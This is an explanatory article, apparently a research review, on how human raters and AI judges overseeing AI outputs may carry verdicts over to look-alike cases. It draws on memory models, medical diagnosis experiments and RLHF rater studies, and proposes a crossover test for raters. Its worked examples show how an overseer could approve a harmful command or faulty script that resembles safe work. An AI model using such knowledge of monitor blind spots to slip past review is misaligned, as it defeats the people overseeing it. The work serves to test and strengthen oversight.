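| | Acts on the live database | Acts on the test copy |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity to each safe memory | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Similarity to each harmful memory | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Activation of 20 safe memories | 20 × 0.8³ = 10.24 | 20 × 0.9³ = 14.58 |
| Activation of 2 harmful memories | 2 × 0.5³ = 0.25 | 2 × 0.4³ = 0.128 |
| Recalled harm share | 0.25 / 10.49 = 2.4% | 0.128 / 14.708 = 0.9% |
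| Verdict | Approve | Approve |

The overseer counts the database as one of the ten features, and it almost triples the share of harmful cases among those recalled. But that share is still far below the alarm level, so both commands get the same verdict. If acting on the live database always does harm, the share for the first command should be 100%.

The numbers are invented, but changing them shows what the error depends on. If the overseer gives the decisive feature as much weight as five ordinary ones, the shares become 12.5% and 0.3%, and the verdicts differ. A weight of four isn't quite enough. Having ten harmful memories instead of two would also make the verdicts differ, with shares of 10.9% and 4.2%. Each uneventful approval adds a safe memory, which makes the next alarm a little less likely. With 200 safe memories and two harmful ones, the share for the dangerous command falls to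 about 0.2%.

Measuring similarity as the share of features in common gives the harmful memories more weight than they would have in MINERVA-DM. In that model, each mismatch cancels a match, so a memory that agrees with the new case on five features out of ten has a similarity of zero, and the two harmful memories would contribute nothing.

The 10% rule is also an addition to MINERVA-DM, which models how likely things seem. Someone still has to decide how likely harm must seem before the overseer acts. Lowering the threshold to 2% would separate these two commands, but it would also stop many harmless ones that look slightly unusual.

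### When memories get in each other's way

In the example, every memory adds something to the total. But memories also compete, and trying to think of one thing often brings up another. Psychologists call this *interference*. Bordalo, Conlon and colleagues (2022), in *Memory and Probability*, point out that MINERVA-DM doesn't include it and propose a model that does. When a person thinks about a possibility H, such as "the cause of death was a flood", the probability of recalling a particular experience e is

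r(e, H) = S(e, H) / Σ S(u, H)

S(e, H) is the average similarity between e and the experiences that belong to H. The sum runs over every experience u in memory, including those irrelevant to the question. A person thinking about deaths in floods may recall an accidental drowning or someone who survived a flood.

To judge between two possibilities, the person draws a sample of memories for each, counts the ones that really belong to it (R₁ and R₂) and discards the rest. The person then estimates the probability of the first as R₁ / (R₁ + R₂).

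This model predicts two errors that a simple count of memories would not. People will overestimate a rare event when someone names it, because the name brings examples to mind. They will also underestimate a category whose members are unlike each other, because no single cue brings many of them to mind.

Bordalo and colleagues tested this on students at Bocconi University in Milan. Each participant saw 40 words one at a time, then estimated the chance that a word picked at random from those 40 would be an animal, and finally listed the words they remembered. Each condition had between 234 and 244 participants.

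| Words shown | Choices in the question | Average error in estimate for "animal" | Animals among recalled words |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% animals, 80% people's names | Animal, anything else | +2.5 points | 40% |
| 40% animals, 60% people's names | Animal, anything else | +1 point | 54% |
| 40% animals, 60% unrelated words | Animal, anything else | +12.7 points | 66% |
| 40% animals, 60% people's names | Animal, man's name, woman's name | about −1 point | 50% |

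The third row has by far the largest effect. The share of animals is the same as in the second row, but people thought more than half of the words were animals because "sled", "pure" and "half" are hard to recall as a group. In the fourth row, splitting the alternative into two named categories removed the overestimate. Participants who recalled relatively more animals also gave higher estimates.

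An evaluator's question often has the same structure as the one in the third row. Scripts that work tend to resemble one another, while scripts can fail in many unrelated ways. If memory works as it did for these students, "this is fine" will come to mind more easily than "something is wrong", even for an evaluator who has seen many failures.

The second experiment tested whether irrelevant memories affect judgements. The 40 images were now words or numbers, half of them orange and half blue. Participants heard that the computer had picked an orange image and had to say how likely it was to be a word. The blue images were irrelevant to this question but still affected the answers. The more blue words there were, the fewer orange words people recalled correctly and the lower their estimates were. When 55% of the orange images were words, people guessed too high if none of the blue images were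 words and too low if all of them were.

This leads to a rather surprising prediction about scripts. Suppose a rater remembers 20 tidy scripts that were safe and two that were harmful, so the true share of harm among them is 9%. Following one version of the paper's formula, let two experiences have a similarity of 1 if they match in both tidiness and safety, 0.5 if they match in only one, and 0.25 if they match in neither.

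- Thinking of "tidy and harmful" succeeds with probability 2 / (2 + 0.5 × 20) = 0.17.
- Thinking of "tidy and safe" succeeds with probability 20 / (20 + 0.5 × 2) = 0.95.
- The estimated chance of harm is 0.17 / (0.17 + 0.95), or about 15%.

The rater might also have seen 40 messy scripts, all harmful. These scripts are not evidence about tidy scripts, but they would come to mind whenever the rater tried to think of harmful ones. The two probabilities of success would then fall to 0.06 and 0.65, and the estimated chance of harm in a tidy script would drop from 15% to 9%. This is below the 10% alarm level from the earlier example, so seeing many harmful messy scripts would make the rater stop worrying about tidy ones. A model that only adds up activations would predict a higher estimate or no change, so an experiment with raters could distinguish the two models.

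The exact numbers are not a reliable guide to how evaluators behave, because the students were estimating the frequency of things they had seen a few minutes earlier, whereas an evaluator has to judge something new. Bordalo and colleagues note that people who face a new situation may also imagine how it would turn out, which their model leaves out. The experiments do show that similar memories can distort an estimate even when every item is simple and recent. They did not test whether a remembered case also changes a professional's verdict, which researchers have studied most directly in medical diagnosis.

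### The case for judging by resemblance

Lejarraga and Hertwig describe how quickly psychologists lost confidence in intuition. In 1967, Peterson and Beach reviewed more than 160 experiments and concluded that probability theory was a good basis for modelling how people draw inferences. Seven years later, Tversky and Kahneman rejected that conclusion and argued that people rely on a small number of heuristics instead.

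Gigerenzer (1991), a prominent critic of Kahneman and Tversky's programme, describes it as having produced a list of "so-called biases" and heuristics to explain them. He and his school argue that simple rules are often accurate and take little effort, provided they suit the environment where people use them. On this view, an experiment designed to make resemblance misleading is weak evidence of how well resemblance works elsewhere. Kahneman and Tversky partly concede this in their 1973 paper, where they write that representative outcomes often are more likely.

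The argument is strong for evaluators. Suppose 1,000 scripts look like good ones and 990 of them are good. Skimming takes thirty seconds per script and a careful check takes ten minutes. A rater who skims saves about 158 hours and lets ten faulty scripts through, so even if careful checks never fail, finding each faulty script takes almost 16 extra hours. That is probably too long if the worst outcome is a folder of lost logs, but well worth it if one of the ten would erase a hospital's records.

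Dougherty used MINERVA-DM in *Integration of the ecological and error models of overconfidence* to predict that people become less overconfident as they gain experience and store it more accurately. But this prediction is about judgements in general. The overseer who remembers 200 safe commands is better informed about ordinary commands than the one who remembers 20, but is also less likely to stop the command that acts on the live database.

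Judging by resemblance works as long as the features people notice go together with the fact they need to know. With AI-written code, a polished style is a poor guide to whether the code works correctly, and it can become a worse one without the evaluator noticing. If the share of faulty scripts among the tidy ones rose from 1% to 5%, an evaluator who judges by tidiness would still approve all of them, and the approval record would not change.

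## Test whether evaluators carry a verdict over to look-alike cases

Testing whether evaluators check every case or repeat old verdicts requires giving them look-alike cases with known answers. Medical researchers have done the most such work, since doctors often see a patient whose symptoms resemble those of a recent patient with another disease. *The influence of context on diagnostic reasoning* (Schmidt, Norman and colleagues, 2024) reviews 43 experiments on context in diagnosis, including the influence of a similar but different earlier case.

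### Experiments on doctors

Later researchers have copied the experiment in *Effect of availability bias and reflective reasoning on diagnostic accuracy* (Mamede, van Gog and colleagues, 2010). It tested 36 residents (qualified doctors training in a specialty) at a hospital in Rotterdam, half in their first year and half in their second. The residents first read six cases, each with a diagnosis, and judged that diagnosis. They then diagnosed eight new cases by first impression. Four of these had findings similar to those in the earlier cases but a different correct diagnosis.

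| | Score on the four look-alikes | Score on the four other cases |
|---|---|---|
| Second-year residents | 1.55 | 2.19 |
| First-year residents | 2.03 | 1.42 |

The second-year residents also gave the old diagnosis in an average of 1.44 out of four cases (36%) when they had seen a similar case earlier, and 0.72 (18%) when they had not. Carry-over error would produce this pattern, but the first-years did better on the look-alikes. Averaged across both groups, scores were about 1.8 with or without a similar earlier case, so the residents as a whole showed no effect.

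Later accounts can obscure this. *Bias Sensitivity in Diagnostic Decision-Making* (Schmidt, Rotgans and Mamede, 2024) lists the experiment as having 18 residents and reports only the second-years' fall in accuracy.

Staal, Alsma and colleagues (2021), in *The relationship between time to diagnose and diagnostic accuracy*, tried to produce the same error in 117 residents at three hospitals. One group first read cases of pneumonia and hypercapnia (too much carbon dioxide in the blood), and the other read cases of Hodgkin's lymphoma and ileus (a blockage of the bowel). Both groups also read four unrelated cases. Everyone then diagnosed the same eight patients, four of whom resembled the pneumonia and hypercapnia cases and four the lymphoma and ileus cases.

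This is a *crossover* design, in which each group serves as the control for the other. Residents in both groups see the same patient with the same test results, and the only planned difference is what they read beforehand. Staal and colleagues found no significant difference in how often the residents gave the old diagnosis. They don't know why, but they suggest that the cases may have had so many plausible diagnoses that the residents started to reason more carefully.

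Monteiro, Sherbino and colleagues (2020), in *The effect of prior experience on diagnostic reasoning*, used ambiguous patient cases, each with five features of one disease and five of another, such as pneumonia and a blood clot in the lung. If an earlier case influences the diagnosis, someone who has just read about pneumonia should choose pneumonia more often. The participants were 32 medical students and between 69 and 79 emergency residents and senior physicians (the paper gives two sets of numbers).

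Across all the pairs, participants chose the disease labelled A 47% of the time when they had seen no related case, and 36% of the time when they had just seen a similar patient with disease A. The paper reports an F value of 7.28 and a p-value of 0.28 for this comparison, but that F value would mean a p-value below 0.001. Either way, participants didn't favour the earlier diagnosis.

The students did better after a related earlier case, naming one of the two supported diseases 84% to 94% of the time, compared with 73% without one. The residents and senior physicians did so 98% of the time, which left almost no room for an effect. Monteiro and colleagues suspect that their balanced cases made experienced doctors think of both diseases. Because both answers were correct, the experiment measures how much memory of an earlier case influences a diagnosis, rather than whether doctors tend to get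 look-alikes wrong.

Li, Cheng and Liu (2020) report the clearest positive result in *Availability Bias Causes Misdiagnoses by Physicians*. They randomly divided 46 residents at a hospital in Wenzhou, China, into two groups. One group watched a news video about dengue fever and checked an encyclopedia entry on it for errors. The other group had no task and did not know about the study. Six hours later, both groups diagnosed eight patients by choosing from four options. Three of the patients had measles, scarlet fever or typhoid, which look like dengue.

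The residents who had read about dengue wrongly diagnosed it in 23 of 69 judgements of look-alike cases, compared with 7 of 69 in the control group. The two groups did about equally well on the unrelated patients. But the reading helped with the patient who did have dengue, as 96% of the dengue group diagnosed that patient correctly, compared with 70% of the control group.

Li and colleagues' results show why a control group is necessary. The control group scored 0.80 on the cases related to dengue and 0.59 on the unrelated ones, so the related cases were easier. The dengue group scored 0.66 and 0.64, so reading about dengue had cancelled out that advantage. Comparing only the dengue group's two scores would have suggested that the reading had no effect. Li and colleagues accuse earlier experimenters of making this kind of comparison, which is unfair to at least one study. In *Exposure to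 Media Information About a Disease Can Cause Doctors to Misdiagnose*, Schmidt, Mamede and colleagues (2014) had 38 residents read about one of two diseases and swapped the diseases between groups, so each group could serve as the other's control.

### How much the medical evidence supports

The table gives the share of look-alikes that received the old diagnosis. It includes another crossover experiment, with 62 residents, from *Specific Disease Knowledge as Predictor of Susceptibility to Availability Bias* (Mamede, Goeijenbier and colleagues, 2020). Where the researchers counted old diagnoses per person, the share is that count divided by the number of look-alikes.

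| Experiment | Residents | With a similar earlier case | Without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mamede and colleagues, 2010, second-years only | 18 | 36% | 18% |
| Schmidt and colleagues, 2014 | 38 | 31% | 15% |
| Li and colleagues | 46 | 33% | 10% |
| Mamede and colleagues, 2020 | 62 | 17% | 14% |
| Staal and colleagues | 117 | No significant difference | |

The three smaller experiments found differences of 16 to 23 points, while the two largest found little or nothing. This pattern is common when the true effect is small or depends on circumstances, because a small experiment reaches statistical significance only if it happens to find a big difference. The 36% and 18% are therefore probably an optimistic basis for planning a new test.

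The studies differ in design as well as sample size. In the experiments by Li and by Schmidt, residents studied one disease in some detail and saw the look-alike cases six hours later, while Staal's residents judged six short cases and went straight on to the next phase. If only freshness in memory mattered, Staal's study should have shown the larger effect. Perhaps how thoroughly people engaged with the earlier material matters more, but this is a guess, because nobody has varied that on its own.

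There is also some evidence from hospitals that a recent case affects professional decisions. Morgenstern (2022), in *Empirical evidence of the availability bias in emergency medicine*, describes a study by Ly of 7,370 American emergency physicians and 416,720 patients with shortness of breath. In the ten days after diagnosing a blood clot in the lung, physicians tested for clots at a rate 1.4 percentage points higher than in the ten days before, a relative increase of 15%. The rate then returned to normal. Diagnosing a collapsed lung had no such effect. The effect of a clot diagnosis was small, and it made physicians check more rather than less.

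 The experiments show that an earlier case can make trained doctors misjudge a look-alike, not that it usually does.

### Whether experience makes the error likelier

The second-years' result in 2010 suggests that experience increases the risk, and the memory models give a reason to expect this, since experienced people have more old cases to recall. But the study compared only 18 people from each year, and the other experiments don't show that experience increases the risk. In the experiment by Monteiro and colleagues, earlier cases helped the students and had no effect on the other participants. The first-years in 2010 may have benefited in the same way, by learning from the earlier cases.

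Knowledge of discriminating features seems to matter more than years of practice. In a 2020 experiment, Mamede and colleagues gave residents two seconds to decide whether a symptom belonged to a disease, then split them into two groups by their answers about discriminating features. Both groups averaged just over three years of practice. After seeing a similar earlier case, the less knowledgeable group repeated the old diagnosis more often, rising from 0.61 to 0.97 times out of four, while the other group repeated it less often, falling from 0.52 to 0.35. Neither change was significant on its own, but the difference between the groups was.

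This fits the view in *Premature closure underlies bias in medical diagnosis in students* (Al Essa, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) that the bias disappears when doctors know enough about the diseases in question. It is also why researchers have tried teaching doctors the features that distinguish look-alike diseases, as in *‘Immunising’ physicians against availability bias in diagnostic reasoning*, as well as asking them to re-read cases reflectively. For someone hiring raters, a short quiz on the distinguishing features is probably more informative than a CV.

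### A crossover test for AI raters

No published study appears to have used this design with people who rate AI outputs. *Bias in the Loop* comes closest. The first three AI suggestions were either all correct or all wrong, which made no meaningful difference to how 2,784 people judged the next seven. But that experiment varied how trustworthy the AI seemed, and the later items were not look-alikes of the earlier ones.

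The medical design can be applied fairly directly to raters of coding agents. Suppose a developer wants to test raters on two pairs from the coding-agent list: the service still running the old version, and the start-up test that used an imitation service.

1. **Write the items.** For each pair, prepare two earlier cases that deserve approval and four look-alikes that deserve rejection. Also prepare a sound version of each look-alike, which differs only in the discriminating feature.
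2. **Try them out.** Give the look-alikes to a few raters who have not seen the earlier cases. Drop any item that everyone gets right or everyone gets wrong, because it can't show a difference.
3. **Divide the raters at random.** One group judges the sound deployments and the other judges the sound start-up tests. Mix in the same unrelated items for both groups, and present it all as ordinary work.
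4. **Give everyone the same look-alikes.** Use a random order and include sound items, so that "reject" isn't always the right answer. No rater should see both versions of an item. Al Essa and colleagues avoided repeats for the same reason, since people learn from meeting a case the first time.
5. **Count the old verdicts.** Carry-over is the rate of old verdicts among raters who saw a matching earlier case, minus the rate among those who did not.

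Here is an invented set of results, showing how often each group wrongly approved the look-alikes:

| | Deployment look-alikes | Start-up test look-alikes |
|---|---|---|
| Group that saw sound deployments | 40% | 14% |
| Group that saw sound start-up tests | 22% | 32% |

With a matching earlier case, the average is (40 + 32) / 2 = 36%. Without one, it is (22 + 14) / 2 = 18%, so carry-over is 18 points. Testing only the first group would give 40 − 14 = 26 points, which is too high because the deployment look-alikes are harder for everybody. The crossover also removes the effect of general leniency, as long as both groups approved the same number of earlier items.

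Errors are harder to trace to a cause with people who rate AI than with doctors. A wrong diagnosis of dengue suggests that the earlier reading caused the error, but a wrong "approve" might have any cause. The comparison between groups accounts for this on average, and asking raters to name the fact that justified their approval would help with individual verdicts.

The analysis should allow for a difference in either direction, because the result can also be negative. *Modeling and Correcting Bias in Sequential Evaluation* (2022) distinguishes assimilation, in which people focus on similarities with earlier items, from contrast, in which they focus on differences. In *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025), an annotator reported something like contrast after reading several very subjective texts in a row, when they tended to score the next ones as less subjective.

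The same test works on AI models that act as judges, and the results so far are mixed. Schmidt, Rotgans and Mamede gave ChatGPT the cases from the 2010 experiment, and its accuracy was the same with and without a similar earlier case. In *AI Can Be Cognitively Biased* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2024), four models scored how relevant documents were to a search. In most set-ups, they gave identical documents lower scores after highly relevant ones than after irrelevant ones, which is a contrast effect. All these models are now old, so a developer would have to repeat the test on the current judge.

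Response time is not a good substitute for the test, because a rater who carries over a verdict may work at the same speed as one who is right. In an exploratory analysis by Staal and colleagues, errors that repeated an earlier diagnosis took 115 seconds on average, the same as correct diagnoses, while other errors took 136 seconds.

### How many judgements the test needs

For two groups of independent judgements, the approximate number needed in each condition is

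n = 2 × 7.85 × p(1 − p) / d²

Here p is the average of the two rates and d is the difference between them. The constant 7.85, which Al Essa and colleagues also use, gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level. For 36% against 18%, p is 0.27 and d is 0.18, so n is about 95. The second-years in 2010 made only 72 judgements per condition, and these weren't independent.

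Several judgements from one rater contain less information than the same number from different raters, because a rater who is careless on one case tends to be careless on others. The usual correction multiplies n by the *design effect*, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of judgements per rater in a condition and ρ (rho) is the correlation between them. With four judgements per rater and a correlation of 0.2, the design effect is 1.6. The test then needs 152 judgements per condition, or 38 raters if each makes four in each condition. This figure is cautious because a crossover cancels out some of the differences between raters.

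Detecting smaller effects takes far more data. Detecting a difference between 27% and 18% takes about 340 independent judgements per condition. Mamede and colleagues found 16.5% against 14% in their 2020 experiment. Detecting a difference that small would take more than 3,000, and they had 248, so their result can't rule out a small effect. Staal and colleagues had up to 468 judgements per condition, enough that they would very probably have detected a difference as large as the one in 2010.

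Adding raters doesn't make up for having too few items. If all four deployment look-alikes hide the version identifier in the same corner of the screen, 500 raters will give a precise estimate for that layout, but the result may not hold when the identifier is somewhere else.

### Separating sensitivity from strictness

A rater can catch every faulty item by rejecting everything. To measure whether raters can actually tell faulty items from sound ones, psychologists use *sensitivity*, written d′ and pronounced "d prime":

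d′ = z(hits) − z(false alarms)

Hits are the share of faulty items the rater flags, and false alarms are the share of sound items the rater flags. The function z converts a share into a position on a bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle. A share of 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1, and 5% becomes about −1.64. A d′ of 0 means the rater flags faulty and sound items equally often.

Suppose raters flag 70% of unfamiliar faults, 15% of look-alike faults and 5% of sound items.

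- For unfamiliar faults, d′ = 0.52 − (−1.64) = 2.17, allowing for rounding.
- For look-alike faults, d′ = −1.04 − (−1.64) = 0.61, again allowing for rounding.

Another rater might be stricter but worse at telling faulty items from sound ones. If this rater flags 40% of the look-alike faults rather than 15%, but also flags 30% of the sound items, d′ is only 0.27.

The sound items need to resemble the faulty ones, which is why every look-alike has a sound version. Raters who flag 5% of sound items overall might flag only 1% of those that look like familiar good work. Using 1% instead of 5% would raise the d′ for look-alike faults from 0.61 to 1.29, even though the raters caught no more of them. If a rater flags none or all of the items of one type, z is infinite, and a common fix is to add 0.5 to the number flagged and 1 to the total.

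The drop in d′ from 2.17 to 0.61 may come from carry-over, from look-alike faults being harder to see, or from both. The crossover can separate the two explanations. If raters who saw no matching earlier case flag 33% of the same look-alikes, with the same 5% false-alarm rate, their d′ is about 1.2. Carry-over then accounts for the fall from 1.2 to 0.61, and item difficulty accounts for the fall from 2.17 to 1.2.

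### Why agreement between raters does not reveal the error

Developers often check their data by measuring how often raters agree, since this doesn't require knowing the right answer. With the figures above, this check would mislead them, because raters agree more on the faults they usually miss. Two independent raters who each flag 70% of unfamiliar faults agree 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of the time. On look-alike faults, where each flags only 15%, they agree 0.15² + 0.85² = 74.5% of the time.

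Taking a majority vote makes this worse. Three raters would together catch 78% of the unfamiliar faults but only 6% of the look-alike faults.

The order of the items also affects how to interpret agreement between raters. If all raters see the same items in the same order, they may agree because they carried over the same verdicts. If each rater gets a random order, as in the Estonian project, some see the sound deployment before its look-alike and others see it after, so part of the carry-over appears as disagreement. A developer might mistake this disagreement for carelessness and discard the raters in the minority, who could be the ones that noticed the version identifier.

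## What has been measured in people who rate AI outputs

Without a crossover test of AI raters, the evidence about them comes from studies of other questions. Many of these test whether raters judge the same thing differently on two occasions. In a carry-over error, the rater does the reverse and judges two different things the same. Whether raters are consistent in these studies therefore doesn't show whether they carry verdicts over.

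### Similar ratings for different harms

Ghafouri and colleagues come closest to observing the error in real feedback data. In PluriHarms, one of their two datasets, 100 people rated the harmfulness of prompts from 0 to 100. Software picked out seven pairs of prompts with similar meanings that the same people had rated. The researchers judged that three pairs made the same request in different words, and that one prompt was more harmful than the other in each of the remaining four.

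| | Same request in different words | One prompt more harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Number of comparisons | 281 | 392 |
| Ratings 15 points apart or less | 70.8% | 65.1% |
| Ratings more than 15 points apart | 29.2% | 34.9% (27.0% in the expected direction, 7.9% in the other) |

People gave similar ratings almost as often when the prompts differed in a way that mattered as when they didn't. (A note in the paper describes the 65.1% as ratings 16 to 30 points apart, but the appendix defines it as 15 or less, which fits the average ratings better.)

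Raters would produce this pattern if they carried a verdict from one prompt to the next, but also if they noticed the difference and thought it was small. In one pair, both prompts asked how to win a child's trust online, but the child was under 12 in one and 14 to 16 in the other. The average ratings were 85.9 and 79.5, and a gap of about six points between two very harmful requests is hard to call a mistake. A single researcher decided which prompt in each pair was worse, and the analysis didn't test whether the order of the prompts or memory of the first one affected the ratings.

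Wording sometimes affected ratings more than content did. Two prompts asked how to push a nuclear reactor past its safety systems. The one about overriding "boron control systems" had an average rating of 79.6, and the one about manipulating "boron levels" averaged 64.7. That gap is more than twice as large as the gaps in three of the four pairs where one prompt was supposed to be worse.

The other dataset, PRISM, contains people's scores for chatbot answers. In 44 cases, one person's scores for exactly the same answer to the same prompt differed by at least 15 points. One rater gave "Hi there! How can I help you today?" scores of 10, 50 and 100. Repeating the earlier score would have been more consistent. It is unclear how common such swings are, because the paper reports that 20% of PRISM pairs were inconsistent in one analysis of 683 pairs and 55% in another of 43,933, at the same similarity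 threshold.

### Why consistent raters may not be safer

The finding that inconsistency runs in one direction depends on a measure called the *inconsistency ratio*:

inconsistency ratio = variance of a person's ratings within one theme / variance expected in a random selection of that person's ratings

Variance measures how widely numbers spread, and a theme is a type of harm, such as privacy violations. A ratio near 1 means that a person's ratings of, for example, privacy prompts vary about as much as a random selection of their ratings. Ghafouri and colleagues treat a lower ratio as a sign of more genuine preferences.

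The more consistent half of the raters gave harm ratings that were 13.2 points higher on average than those from the less consistent half. If both halves rated the same prompts equally often, dropping the less consistent half would raise the overall average by about 6.6 points.

To test how this affects labels, the researchers repeatedly drew five raters for each prompt and took a majority vote, counting a rating above 50 as "harmful". Compared with drawing from everyone, drawing only from the consistent half changed the label of 17 prompts, and drawing only from the inconsistent half changed 11. The 18.6% in the paper's summary may combine both comparisons, since all 28 prompts would be 18.6% of about 150, while 17 would be 18.6% of about 91. The changes show that the choice of raters matters, but they don't show which label is right.

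Someone who rates every privacy prompt 70 has a ratio of 0, the best possible score, even if the prompts call for very different ratings. Removing raters with high ratios could therefore remove people who notice differences between prompts and keep those who make carry-over errors. Ghafouri and colleagues didn't test this, and they leave open whether filtering by the ratio would improve a reward model.

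### An example shown before the rating starts

In *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025) recruited 259 people to compare clips of a simulated self-driving car and randomly assigned them to three groups. Before the comparisons, one group watched the car obey the traffic laws and overtake safely, another watched it drift across lanes and crash, and the third saw no video.

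Everyone then compared 15 pairs of clips. All the clips showed legal driving, but one in each pair was faster and left less room for mistakes. After attention checks, the researchers analysed the answers of 46 people per group.

People who had seen the crash preferred the cautious clips more than people who had seen the safe drive (p = 0.015). The effect size, Cliff's delta, was 0.31. This means that if we pick one person at random from each group, the one who saw the crash is more likely to be the more cautious, by 31 percentage points (for example, 65.5% against 34.5%).

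The written comments suggest that the videos changed what people believed about the car. GPT-4 rated how safe the comments made the car sound, and the scores were lower after the crash video. Since a single short video had this effect, a developer could also use examples to give raters a more accurate picture of a system.

Two details weaken the result. Neither video group differed significantly from the group that saw no video (p = 0.229 for the crash and p = 0.847 for the safe drive). The analysis also used only answers that people were extremely confident about. If the videos affected confidence as well as preferences, the answers left in each group may not be comparable.

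Raters may be right to let the video influence them. Dandekar and colleagues argue that raters should consider what the trained system will be able to do. A short route along a cliff is better than a long detour only if the car can follow it accurately. They simulated both an agent that sometimes moves at random on a grid and a rater who assumes a certain rate of random moves.

| Agent's actual rate of random moves | Average return if the rater assumes 0% | Average return if the rater assumes 50% |
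|---|---|---|
| 0% | 7.92 | 3.47 |
| 50% | −8.45 | −7.36 |

The return is the agent's total reward, so higher is better. The researchers tried four actual rates of random moves, and assuming the correct rate gave the best return at three of them. When the actual rate was 10%, assuming no random moves worked better.

The experiment shows that one earlier example can affect how people rate an AI's later behaviour. The example changed how cautious people were in general, somewhat as finding a blood clot led emergency physicians to test more patients for clots. People did not repeat a specific verdict, and the later clips did not look like the video. A rater who has approved good scripts all morning might similarly become more trusting, but the comparison between the safe video and no video gives little support for that.

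### Reasoning ability and consistency

A developer would want to hire people who are less prone to these problems, if they exist. Ghafouri and colleagues found that age, education, politics and psychological traits explained almost none of the differences in the inconsistency ratio among 97 raters. *Governance Challenges in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Alsagheer, Kamal and colleagues, 2025) reports a much more hopeful result, but from only ten people.

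The ten took a 20-question reasoning test, and the researchers grouped them by score. The ten then marked 25 of GPT-4's answers to other reasoning questions as correct or incorrect, and did so again in a second round. A doctoral student in psychology supplied the right verdicts.

| Group | Verdicts that stayed the same | Verdicts that differed from the student's |
|---|---|---|
| High reasoning scores | 92% | 8% |
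| Low reasoning scores | 45% | 34% |

The 45% is odd, because tossing a coin in both rounds would leave about 50% of the verdicts unchanged. The paper doesn't give the size of the groups, and its results mention "legal experts" who do not appear in the description of the participants. The rating task also used the same kind of question as the test, so it isn't surprising that people who can solve reasoning problems are better at marking them. This is little evidence of how well they would rate code or medical advice.

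The experiment repeated the same items, so it cannot show whether good reasoners notice the difference between two similar items. A person could give each repeated item the same verdict both times and still approve both log-deleting scripts.

### A proposal about raters' working conditions

*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) suggests that raters under prolonged strain start to prefer answers that comfort and validate the user. The paper presents a plan for testing this hypothesis but reports no data from raters. Its evidence about strain comes mainly from content moderators, who do related work.

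The authors use a simple formula for how such a shift would enter the data:

average preference = p₀ + fδ

Here p₀ is the share of raters who would normally prefer an answer, f is the fraction of judgements made in the altered state, and δ is how much that state changes the share. With illustrative values of 20% for f and 15 percentage points for δ, the average share moves by 3 points.

The same arithmetic applies to carry-over error. Suppose raters have recently seen a matching case in 20% of their judgements of a look-alike, and this makes them 18 percentage points more likely to approve the look-alike. Its average approval rate then rises by 3.6 percentage points. Adding raters would not reduce this shift, because the error is systematic.

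Raters who share an employer, a schedule and a queue of tasks may also become more alike in their judgements. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk calculate that 1,000 raters in clusters of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 within each cluster, would provide only as much information as about 48 independent raters. They note that nobody has directly measured this correlation among people who rate AI.

Their planned audit looks for signs of the hypothesised preference in AI models. It uses 200 prompts, divided equally between trauma, loneliness, neutral questions and borderline safety cases, and measures features such as how early an answer validates the user's feelings. A pilot would compare three versions of the open model Tulu 3 8B to test whether the measurements are reliable, not whether strain affected anyone. Testing directly whether a rater's preference for validating answers grows with exposure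 to distressing material requires companies' internal records.

Those records would also help researchers study carry-over. According to Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, available preference data often includes timestamps, but rater IDs are less reliable and a rater's earlier items are usually missing. Without knowing what a rater saw before a case, a researcher can't tell whether the rater repeated an old verdict.

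### Reference answers and earlier scores

*Studying the Effects of Cognitive Biases in Evaluation of Conversational Agents* (Santhanam, Karduni and Shaikh, 2020) examined how seeing a given score anchors people's ratings. In the study, 77 crowdworkers each rated 50 sets of chatbot replies for readability and coherence, using any numbers they liked. About half saw a reference reply with a score of 100. Separately, about half rated both qualities on one screen, while the others rated them on separate screens.

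| Layout | Average rating without → with the reference | Agreement on readability | Agreement on coherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both questions on one screen | 58.9 → 72.9 | 0.74 → 0.92 | 0.76 → 0.86 |
| One question per screen | 61.3 → 69.0 | 0.87 → 0.84 | 0.15 → 0.73 |

The reference moved ratings towards 100 in both layouts and increased agreement in three of four comparisons. Raters may have agreed more only because they copied the same starting point.

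A more favourable explanation is that, on an open-ended scale, people also use a reference score of 100 to decide which numbers to give. Raters saw the reference text and its score together, so the experiment can't separate their effects, and Santhanam and colleagues call it exploratory. Raters could also see the reference as they judged, whereas people usually carry over a verdict from memory.

*Bias by Necessity* (2026) reports an experiment in which 312 people made general estimates after seeing an anchor either before or after the relevant facts. The paper scores each estimate by its distance from the anchor, divided by the distance between the anchor and the true value. A score of 0 means copying the anchor, and 1 usually means getting the right answer. The average score was 0.51 when the anchor came first and 0.68 when it came last. If the anchor were 100 and the true value 200, those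 scores would correspond to estimates of about 151 and 168. A verdict that comes to mind before a rater reads a new case might likewise have more influence than one remembered afterwards, but the participants in this experiment weren't rating AI.

*Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) tested AI judges instead of people. Seven of eight models gave lower scores when the prompt contained information about an earlier score. The shift was largest for Claude 4.5 Sonnet, at 0.7 points. As in the 2020 experiment, the design doesn't separate the effect of the number from the effect of the text around it. The results aren't evidence about human raters, but they show that replacing them with models doesn't automatically remove the problem.

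Studies of people labelling ordinary text show that earlier judgements can affect later ones, even within one item. *Annotation Sensitivity* (2023) cites an experiment by Beck and colleagues in which people labelled tweets as hate speech and as offensive language. The labellers marked 46.6% of tweets as hate speech when that question came first and 39.3% when it came second. *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* also cites order effects in ratings of emotional intensity and product reviews. These tasks resemble AI rating, but none of these results concerns similar-looking cases that need different verdicts.

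### Confident wording hides factual errors

*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) provides the clearest measurement of what raters miss. The researchers gave AI models hidden instructions to answer either cautiously or with authority. They asked crowdworkers to mark the errors in the answers and told them to check facts on Wikipedia or Google. The researchers then checked 300 of the examples themselves to estimate the true error rates.

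| Style of answer | Factual errors according to crowdworkers | Factual errors according to the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No special instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

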